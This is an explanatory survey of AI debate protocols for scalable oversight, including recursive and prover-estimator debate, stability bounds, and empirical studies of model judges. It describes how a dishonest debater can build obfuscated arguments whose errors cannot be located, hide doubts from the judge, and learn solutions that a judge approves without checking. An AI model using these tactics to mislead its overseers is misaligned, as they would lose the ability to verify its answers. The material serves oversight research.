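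Both players can work out the number of rounds in advance, but neither gains by saving a claim for the end, because the judge can test the last claim in dispute. A known ending is therefore dangerous mainly when the judge can't check the final claim. A losing player can't prolong the debate either, because each round halves what remains in dispute.

The opponent has to know where the error is. If a calculation of a million steps contains one wrong step, an opponent that guesses which half to pursue in each round has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. An honest opponent instead reruns the disputed part in each round, which in total takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation. Allowing cross-examination shortens the debate to a single exchange. The proposer writes out every step, the opponent points to one, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones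 it depends on.

Recursive protocols for questions that need human judgement similarly stop when a person can judge the one remaining claim. Li and colleagues' version sets the number of divisions in advance, so the proposer has to break the question down far enough for a person to judge what remains within that limit. Disputes in ordinary language may not divide neatly. For example, splitting the iceberg argument into smaller steps would not by itself have settled what "displacement" meant.

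## Protocols that split a claim into smaller claims

Every error in a calculation happens at a particular step, so repeatedly halving the disputed part leads to it. Recursive debate applies the same idea to claims in ordinary language. The proposer supports a claim with several sub-claims, and the opponent picks the one it believes is wrong. The proposer then has to support that sub-claim in the same way, and so on until one small claim remains. The judge's verdict on that claim decides the debate.

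*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model, the programmer, submits a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

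Splitting a claim into smaller claims can save the judge a great deal of work. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims and there are three levels of splitting, the full argument ends in 970,299 small claims, and the judge has to check only the one that the debate reaches. But to reach a false claim, the opponent has to pick correctly at every level. If only one of the small claims is false and the opponent picks at random, it has a 1 in 970,299 chance of finding that claim.

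Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this isn't always possible, because the version a person could judge may be too long for the model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning is short.

### Rules for following one path

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the rules their team developed for recursive debates between people. In each round, the debaters state their claims and object to each other's. One claim and its objection then become the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

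Some of the rules close loopholes. A debater can mislead the judge with claims that are all true, so the rules also let debaters argue about which answer those claims support. A losing debater could keep returning to the same question to prevent the debate from reaching a claim the judge could check. The rules therefore make a debater give up a little of its score to choose the next claim, and the debate ends if neither is willing to do so.

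Uncertain claims need a different kind of scoring. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favor the debater who exaggerated 98% of the time. The team therefore used a logarithmic score, under which the honest estimate scores higher on average (−0.098 versus −0.184, using natural logarithms).

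### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules solved Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest proposer can build an argument that both players know contains an error but neither can easily find it.

Suppose the question is whether a large number is prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but finding its factors would take an impractically long time. The dishonest proposer says that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Both players know that one of these sub-claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to pick the false one reliably, round after round.

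A judge might become suspicious of this argument because factoring is known to be hard. More worryingly, Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and that these looked much like honest arguments.

In their method, the proposer chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the proposer's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The proposer argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. The method works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the proposer picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false. Splitting each claim again gives four claims, of which exactly one is false.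 After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so someone would have to check half of them for an even chance of finding it.

The honest opponent can only say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step seems fine, and two players who disagree about whether the risk of an error is small or large. One of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 claims when the team had written out less than half of it. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims would be only about 74% sure that all of them were true.

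An honest player may not be able to avoid this problem by giving a simpler argument. Experience and intuition often give experts good reason to be confident in an answer, even when they cannot break their reasoning into steps that a layperson could check. Their explanation may therefore be structured differently from the reasoning that convinced them, and they may not know where the explanation is weakest.

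Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose an error. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Later protocols try to make the second condition a rule.

### Stating probabilities instead of picking a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, no longer requires the opponent to know where the error is. The opponent, which the paper calls the estimator, only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The proposer, or prover, tries to show that these estimates are wrong. The corrected version of 2026 works as follows:

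1. The proposer answers the question "yes" or "no", and the opponent states a probability for "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or "no", and the proposer earns a small reward if it matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the opponent's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The opponent states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. These figures also imply a probability for the claim being split.
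4. A random draw picks one of the combinations, and an agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the proposer said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
5. The proposer chooses a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim and its probability. At the bottom, the judge's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

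The opponent loses whatever the proposer gains. Suppose the opponent gave a claim a probability of 70%, but its later probabilities for the sub-claims imply 40%. A proposer that said "too high" gains 0.30 on average, before weighting, and one that said "too low" loses 0.30. The proposer therefore gains by predicting how the opponent's probability will differ from the one its later answers imply or, at the end, from the judge's.

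The weights increase with each round by a factor of ρ (rho). If ρ is 4 and there are three levels of splitting, the initial reward is at most 1/256, and the later rewards have weights of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The increasing weights protect an honest proposer from an opponent that gives false estimates at the top and accurate ones lower down, because the proposer gains more when the estimates change than it lost earlier.

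An example with invented figures shows why an obfuscated argument no longer gives the proposer an advantage. The proposer's argument needs all of 99 sub-claims to be true, but one is false and neither player knows which. The opponent can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every sub-claim a probability of about 99% and the main claim a probability of 0. If the proposer calls one of the 99% estimates too low, it is right 98 times out of 99 and gains about 0.01 each time. The other time it loses about 0.99, so on average it gains nothing, even though the opponent hasn't found the error.

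### The stability condition

The same estimates can defeat an honest proposer. Suppose that all 99 sub-claims are true, but the opponent says that exactly one is false. The opponent is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim. With one level of splitting and a ρ of 4, the opponent does better by lying, because the proposer would earn 0.0625 against a truthful opponent but only about 0.01 against this one.

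The protocol can reward honest proposers reliably only if their arguments are stable. Suppose each sub-claim's estimated answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim is then wrong with probability at most

ρ × ε

and this has to hold for every ε and for every way the errors might occur together. When all 99 sub-claims have to be true, errors of 1/99 on each can overturn the main claim with certainty, so ρ is 99.

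Arguments that rest on a lot of evidence can be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies show a drug is effective, when two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those are chosen at random from the two thirds in favour, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

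*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described a version in which the opponent estimated the probability of each sub-claim as if it knew whether the earlier ones were true. The 2026 paper reports that the original theorem contained an error because its definition of stability also used these conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. The two kinds of probability can differ greatly, as in the example of 99 sub-claims. Each sub-claim has an overall probability of 99%, but the opponent's figures imply that the last one is certainly false if the first 98 are true.

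### What the guarantee promises

An honest proposer that can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d + 1)

whatever the opponent does, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, or about 0.0039. A proposer that is right on 70% of questions earns on average no more than 70% of that, about 0.0027, plus a margin that the opponent can shrink by using more computation. Honesty is therefore more profitable, but only by about 0.0012 in a game whose last reward can be close to 1 or −1. Training would need many debates to detect such a small difference.

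The guarantee does not cover a correct answer if the proposer knows only unstable arguments for it, so the protocol may reject that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest proposer still can't expect to gain. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, which often depend on every step being correct, and estimates for claims that depend on imprecise evidence.

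The protection against dishonest proposers comes from a proof that the opponent can choose estimates the proposer can't tell from the truth. The proof starts with an opponent that considers all combinations of answers equally likely. If a test built from the proposer's own strategy can tell the opponent's estimates from the true answers, the estimates are adjusted to make that test less successful. Repeating this step a limited number of times leaves no such test.

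These tests measure differences averaged over all the questions that might come up, so the guarantee also holds only on average, and the payoff may favour the wrong player on a particular question. The adjustments also depend on the proposer's strategy, so the proof has to fix that strategy before constructing the opponent's. The result is therefore only a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the proposer changes its strategy, the old estimates may no longer be good enough.

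The proof shows that a suitable opponent exists, but it doesn't show how to train one in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The bound on the opponent's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the opponent several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer usually faces an opponent adapted to its current strategy.

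### Objections to the protocol

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it changed much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. A judge can easily avoid deception by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so she had always thought the hard part was telling honest arguments from similar dishonest ones. She thought the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because the stability condition excludes arguments in which small errors accumulate. It may still be useful if honest players can usually find several independent lines of evidence, and Barnes thought the debaters in her own experiments might have done this more often.

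Another commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the error is and the opponent doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two players with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. An opponent that is right may still lose to a much stronger proposer, which limits how far a developer could use a weaker, trusted model as the opponent.

A third objection was that people make systematic mistakes. If people always find cheerful claims more plausible, for example, the proposer could steer the debate towards claims where this bias helps it. Irving agreed that this was a serious issue and that the protocol doesn't resolve it.

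### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Four of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper had a simpler protocol by October of that year. The earlier paper had said that a guarantee could probably hold only on average, but Li and colleagues prove one that holds for every question, for the same class of stable problems.

As in ordinary recursive debate, the proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the opponent shows that the main claim is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. After d levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer matches the person's and loses otherwise.

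Li and colleagues' example is a claim about statistical methods that people would accept if a majority of published papers were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 of them, two thirds, do so. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim:

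(2/3 − 1/2) ÷ 2/3 = 1/4

If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false sub-claim is enough to reverse the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by pointing out that one error would reverse the majority, even if it doesn't know which papers are bad.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. The opponent gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims that could reverse the main claim if their answers changed has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight across all the sub-claims. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, because at least 17 answers would have to change to reverse the main claim. The total is then 66/17, or just under 4. If an argument needs all of its 99 sub-claims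 to be true, each one needs a weight of 1, and the total is 99. Li and colleagues' measure equals the ρ in the stability condition.

The opponent also uses the weights to pick a sub-claim, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the total weight. If the main claim is false, correcting all the false answers would reverse it, so together those answers have weight at least 1. The opponent therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the proposer again has to defend a false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. The table shows the guaranteed chance of catching a lie after three levels when every split has the same form.

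| How each claim depends on its sub-claims | Sensitivity | Chance of a catch in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Both of 2 must be true** | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| **A majority must be true, and the proposer says two thirds are** | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| **A majority must be true, and the proposer says 50 of 99 are** | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| **All 99 must be true** | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The stable majority has a large advantage over checking every claim. The opponent has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a lie hidden among 970,299 (99³) small claims. Repeating the debate 293 times raises the chance of catching it at least once to at least 99%. A single debate is much less informative, since a dishonest proposer might still have a 63 in 64 chance of winning.

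The first row shows that limiting sensitivity does not by itself get rid of obfuscated arguments. The formal-logic argument described earlier splits each claim into two, so its sensitivity is 2 at each level, below a limit of 4. But after ten levels the chance of catching the lie is 1 in 1,024. The protocol can expose obfuscation with a reasonable amount of work only if the argument is also fairly shallow.

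### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

An honest proposer wins every debate if its argument is stable and it can answer every sub-claim, because it passes each sensitivity check and the person agrees with it at the end. If the proposer's answer is wrong, an opponent following the prescribed method almost certainly catches the error over enough repetitions. This guarantee holds for any sub-claims and answers the proposer chooses, so the opponent doesn't have to adapt its method.

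Repeating the debate matters because, in a single debate, an opponent that knows where the error is would do better to go straight to it than to pick at random. With enough debates, the prescribed method wins almost every time, so no other strategy can do noticeably better.

The theory applies only if the proposer has a suitable way to split the problem and the opponent can calculate the sensitivity. Li and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test whether a dominant strategy is easier to learn.

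### What the lower bound says

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of checking such an argument can do much better, as long as it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right at least 1 − ε of the time needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

answers from people. For 99% reliability with three levels, that is 63 answers when ρ is 4 and about 951,000 when ρ is 99. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument at once and has an honest opponent to help it.

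The proof works because a checker that can ask only a few questions must leave most possible errors unexamined. In a sensitive argument, changing a small set of answers could reverse the main claim, and the checker will rarely ask about any of them. It therefore behaves almost the same way whether the claim is true or false.

Someone with a sensitive argument can still look for a more stable argument for the same claim, since the bound applies to the argument and not to the question. Li and colleagues also suggest that a protocol might make better use of the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. One could also assume that human judgements follow some known pattern, so that a checker can infer some answers from others. Classic results on interactive proofs gain a great deal of power by exploiting the internal structure of a calculation. Doing the same for human judgement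 would be like reading the code that produces people's opinions, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

### Training models on the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first complete attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They first used separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as proposer and opponent, and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a given answer to a QuALITY reading question was correct. Much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final sub-claims by majority vote over several checks.

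In each of up to 100 iterations, the models debated every question in a batch three times. Guan and Hou then trained the opponent to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth. Every five iterations, they also updated the proposer with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for finding sub-claims that the opponent had estimated badly and for producing arguments that led to correct answers, and penalized it for moving too far from the original model.

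Neither player learned much. The small opponent's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative and never positive for long, and its behaviour changed little from the original model's. The larger models did no better, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The opponent gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. An opponent that always gives 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true, so its estimates give the proposer and the judge no information.

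Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the opponent's weaknesses. The detailed results support a more modest conclusion, that the models failed to learn. The proposer hardly changed, so it probably did not learn to exploit anything, and random guessing by two untrained players would look much the same.

The experiment also departed from the theory in several ways. The opponent trained on labels from the stronger models, so its reward was not the exact opposite of the proposer's. Guan and Hou repeated the final checks to reflect the stability requirement. Repeating them makes the judge's verdict more reliable, but it can't make the main claim less dependent on individual sub-claims, particularly when the sub-claims are barely relevant to it. The theory also assumes a proposer that can break down a problem and answer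 the parts, which these small models often could not do.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and they don't consider their results a refutation. They also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. The Google DeepMind proposer did learn from debate, but it was a far more capable model playing a simpler game.

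The theory describes how players should behave once they have found good strategies, so a failure to find them in one small study is weak evidence about whether honesty would be rewarded. The failure does count against the assumption that a developer could apply the protocol as written and expect ordinary training to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already warned that experiments might need more flexible rules. Evidence against the theory itself would have to come from experiments with capable players and stable arguments in which the proposer's reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate.

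Guan and Hou propose building up to such a test in stages. They would start with small claims that a program can check, keep only arguments whose sub-claims support the main claim, and train the opponent to give accurate probabilities before it faces a learning proposer. They would introduce long arguments with hidden errors last. Their experiment did not measure obfuscation, the problem that motivated the protocol, so it does not show whether the protocol helps with it.

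## What the judge sees, checks and writes down

Recursive protocols are designed to leave the judge one small claim to check. In the Google DeepMind runs and similar experiments, the judge instead reads a whole solution and a critique of it, and follows a page of instructions on what to do with them. Those instructions are as much a part of the protocol as the speaking order, because the debaters learn whatever wins the judge's approval under them.

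### What the judge can see

If the judge cannot read the source material, as in the QuALITY experiments, a debater can win by finding the right passage and quoting it. In mathematics and programming, the judge usually has the whole problem and the whole answer, and a debater can then earn reward only by changing how the judge assesses them.

Debate setups differ in whether the judge sees the debaters' private reasoning. The judge did not see it in the Google DeepMind runs, so a proposer could keep doubts about its answer private and write a confident solution without losing reward. Showing the judge this reasoning would expose those doubts at first. But each exposed doubt would reduce the proposer's reward, so the proposer would probably learn to stop writing doubts down, whether or not its answers had improved. Elasky and colleagues let the judge read the opponent's reasons for agreeing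 or disagreeing, but they trained no models, so the opponent was under no training pressure to disguise those reasons.

In preliminary tests with one of their models, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and they dropped the questions.

### The question the judge has to answer

| Question for the judge | What earns the proposer reward | What earns the opponent reward |
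|---|---|---|
| **Is the final answer right?** | Reaching the right answer by any route | Making the judge doubt the answer |
| **Is the reasoning sound?** | Writing steps that hold up under inspection | Finding any gap, including a harmless one |
| **Who argued better?** | Being more persuasive than the opponent | Being more persuasive than the proposer |

Most recent experiments use the first question because a program can compare final answers with a reference. But as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a flawed argument can still reach the right number, so a judge that learns of a mistake may have to solve the problem itself before it can rule on the answer.

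In an invented example, 60 of 100 solutions are sound and correct, 30 are flawed and wrong, and 10 are flawed but reach the right answer. A judge that spots every flaw with the opponent's help, and rejects every flawed solution, is right about soundness all 100 times but about the final answer only 90 times. To judge the other ten answers correctly, it would have to work them out itself, and a judge that could do that reliably wouldn't need the debate.

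In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report running into this in pilot debates on mathematics. Models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The researchers suspected that the models had memorized the problems, so they collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, but the same thing happened. Under the rules, an opponent that correctly points out the nonsense in such a solution should still lose, because the final answer is correct. They suggest marking solutions against a rubric, where each item is a smaller claim that a judge can check.

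Asking the judge whether the argument is sound avoids this problem but rewards the opponent for pedantry, because almost any written argument skips something. The Google DeepMind runs mixed the two standards. The judge was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was correct, but also to count a solution as incorrect if it cited an advanced result without proving it. A judge that followed the second instruction could reject a right answer, and the team would count that as a mistake.

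A judge that can solve the problem may ignore the debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight protocol. They suggest that evaluators may answer a question themselves when they know the answer. In that case, high judge accuracy is weak evidence that the protocol would help on questions the judge can't answer.

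### Reasoning, probabilities and repeated votes

The Google DeepMind instructions told the judge to think step by step before naming the winner. If the judge names the winner first, anything it writes afterwards can only justify that choice. If it reasons first, it may find the error while reworking a step, so the proposer gets more reward for steps that are still right when the judge reworks them. Answering at once rewards arguments that make a good first impression, and the weakened judge described earlier, which had no private reasoning, was much easier to hack.

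A plain verdict also discards information. If the judge accepts any answer it considers more than 50% likely, raising that probability from 55% to 95% earns the proposer nothing, while raising it from 45% to 55% earns the full reward. Using the judge's probability as the reward makes every percentage point count equally. But it also gives a debater a reason to go on persuading after the case is effectively decided, and it depends on the judge's probabilities reflecting how likely the answer is to be correct. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study did reasonably well at this, since the judgements they were most confident about after a debate were also more reliable. Judges who started with low confidence gained more from the debate.

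Kenton and colleagues used the average of eight judge votes as a reward. This average approximates a probability, but it measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, not how confident it claims to be. If the judge accepts an answer 75% of the time, a single vote gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation to 0.15, so training can tell slightly better answers from slightly worse ones much sooner. Averaging does not correct an error that the judge makes in all eight votes.

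Averaging also rewards partial success. In those runs, the opponent's quibbles about wording won a few votes but rarely a majority, and each of those votes was worth an eighth of the reward. The table below gives the opponent's expected reward under an average and under a majority of nine votes (nine to avoid ties), using invented success rates.

| What the opponent writes | Chance that one vote goes its way | Average of the votes | Majority of nine |
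|---|---|---|---|
| **Concession** | 5% | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| **Quibble** | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Bluff that the judge tends to believe** | 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| **Real error** | 80% | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A majority rule rewards pointing out a real error 20 times as much as a quibble, while averaging rewards it about three times as much. But the majority rule also raises the reward for a bluff that fools the judge more often than not. Because it strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has, it would suit a good judge but make a bad judge's verdicts worse.

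Different judges might make different errors. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges, some of whom voted independently while others deliberated first. Human panels did best with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, a gain only about three points larger than a single human judge's. No panel rule significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even with more judges.

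When a panel of model judges was not diverse, deliberation led judges in the minority to give up a correct answer more often than it led them to adopt one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident beforehand. In diverse panels, the opposite was true. Adding copies of one judge and letting them deliberate may therefore spread an error that separate votes would have left visible.

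### Five pairs of debaters and judges

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what a judge does with a critique. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The proposer wrote a solution, the opponent decided whether it agreed, and the two then spoke simultaneously for two rounds. The judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The study compared this debate format with open consultancy.

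The gains below are in percentage points of macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5** | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash** | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-122B and 35B** | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| **gpt-oss-120B and 20B** | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
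| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. Debate mainly helped the judge spot incorrect solutions. On the three successful pairs, the judge's F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions and by 4 to 7 for correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it had been too reluctant to accept correct solutions when it judged alone. The largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

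About half of debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones. This hurt consultancy most. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved by nearly 7 points and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the rest, at least for programming, where running two consultants instead of one did not close the gap.

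### Choosing what to compare it with

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems in a rewritten version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* The new results, again in macro-F1, include a judge that sees only the proposer's solution, with no speeches for or against it:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B and 35B** | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
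| **gpt-oss-120B and 20B** | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, for a total of five out of eight combinations of models and task. That count is correct if debate is compared with consultancy. Compared with a judge that reads only the solution, debate helped the first pair by five points, made no real difference to the second, and hurt the third. Consultancy did badly on all three because hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge agree too readily. A developer who isn't using debate would have little reason to let the proposer defend its solution, so the solution alone is arguably the fairer comparison. In the three original successes, debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

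A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments also objected in the comments that macro-F1 might automatically favour debate. If half of all answers are correct, a judge who accepts a random half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy pushes judges towards accepting answers, so it could score lower for this reason alone.

Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on programming. Its judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge guessing at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the measured difference was 14 points. They also recomputed the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is zero for any random guesser. All five successes remained significant.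 The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, between 2.5 and 10.9 points, but also significant.

The same commenter thought that without an adversarial opponent, the protocol was really a grader with extra scaffolding. The authors agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial games in training.

### Two conditions for a useful opponent

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three successful pairs in the May study from the other two. Every debater in all five pairs was better at judging solutions (76% to 91%) than at producing them (60% to 74%), so having this gap does not explain why only three pairs succeeded.

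The results did track whether the opponent classified solutions better than the judge did alone. The opponent was slightly worse than the judge in the larger gpt-oss pair's programming debates, and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair. In the three successful pairs, the opponent was clearly better, and the judge's score after a debate came within three points of the opponent's.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critique instead of summarizing it. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasons with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so. "Short" debates and consultancies leave out the rebuttals and further speeches.

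| Debater and judge | Consultancy | Short consultancy | Debate | Short debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5** | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash** | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.5-122B and 35B** | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| **gpt-oss-120B and 20B** | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of cases when only the proposer spoke, but in 31% when an opponent also spoke. It apparently relied on the opponent's opinion instead. Each programming figure is based on roughly 40 sampled transcripts, about 20 for each type of verdict, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

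Two transcripts show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes, one for each node, add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible s is 2n − 1. Judging alone, the larger Qwen judge worked through the supplied examples, drew up a table of checks, and accepted the program. In the debate, the opponent gave the correct minimum and a case that broke the program, n = 3 and s = 3. The judge rederived the minimum, found that s must be at least 5 for n = 3, and changed its verdict.

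In the second, the opponent correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote its own table, where it listed 0 as a special case in the program. The program had no such case and would have printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. Its written reasons looked like a check, and anyone who read them without the program would have believed them.

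### Does the judge have to check anything?

Both conditions failed on both unsuccessful pairs, so the study can't show which mattered. The first alone may be enough to explain the results. When the gpt-oss judge stopped checking, its score did not fall, because it had replaced its own answers with those of an opponent about as accurate as itself. If the opponent had been right 85% of the time and the judge alone 70%, copying the opponent would have raised the judge's score to 85% without any checking.

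Other figures from the June post suggest that even the better judges copy a good deal. The post reports the judge's recall, normally the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, separately for cases where the opponent was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Debater and judge | Opponent right | Opponent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120B and 20B** | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| **Qwen3.5-122B and 35B** | 0.875 | 0.466 |
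| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" the opponent, despite instructions to check for itself. That seems too strong, because a judge that always copied the opponent would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, and these judges resisted roughly half the time. The opponent also tends to be wrong on harder problems, where any judge would do worse. Still, the larger Qwen judge shows the biggest drop of the three, even though it is the one whose written reasons for correct verdicts contained a check 94% to 99% of the time. A judge can evidently write out a derivation and still reach the conclusion the opponent argued for.

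A judge that copies the opponent's verdict does little harm while the opponent is honest and free to agree with the proposer. Under constant-sum rewards, however, the opponent would earn the full reward by objecting to everything, the judge would reject every answer, and the proposer would learn nothing. Checking the critique may therefore matter little when a developer uses debate to label answers, but it may determine whether training works when those labels become rewards.

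Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before labelling. On a small set of questions with known answers, a developer would measure whether the opponent classifies solutions better than the judge alone, and read some of the judge's reasons to see whether it checks. They caution that, with only five pairs, their explanation is a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. In every pair, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters, which could help it follow their arguments or make them all miss the same errors.

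### Reasons that shrink during training

In the Google DeepMind runs, Kenton and colleagues found that when the proposer had no opponent, the judge's visible response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and its assessment became more superficial. The judge's weights and instructions stayed the same. Only the text it read changed, because the proposer had learned to write solutions that this judge approved without much work.

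The judge gave such approval when it wrongly accepted the proposer's argument in the problem about the secretary's letters. The proposer had written that the secretary types letter 9 first and then the rest of the pile. The judge reversed this order in its summary, putting letter 9 last, and declared the reasoning sound. It had followed the argument's outline well enough to repeat it but had not noticed what the argument said. Its instructions to ignore persuasive language evidently offered little protection.

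Shorter reasons from the judge could serve as a warning sign, since a developer can measure their length without knowing any correct answers. But the sign would be ambiguous, because clearer solutions also take fewer words to check, and the weakened judge's responses became shorter in every version of the protocol, including those where debate kept its verdicts more accurate.

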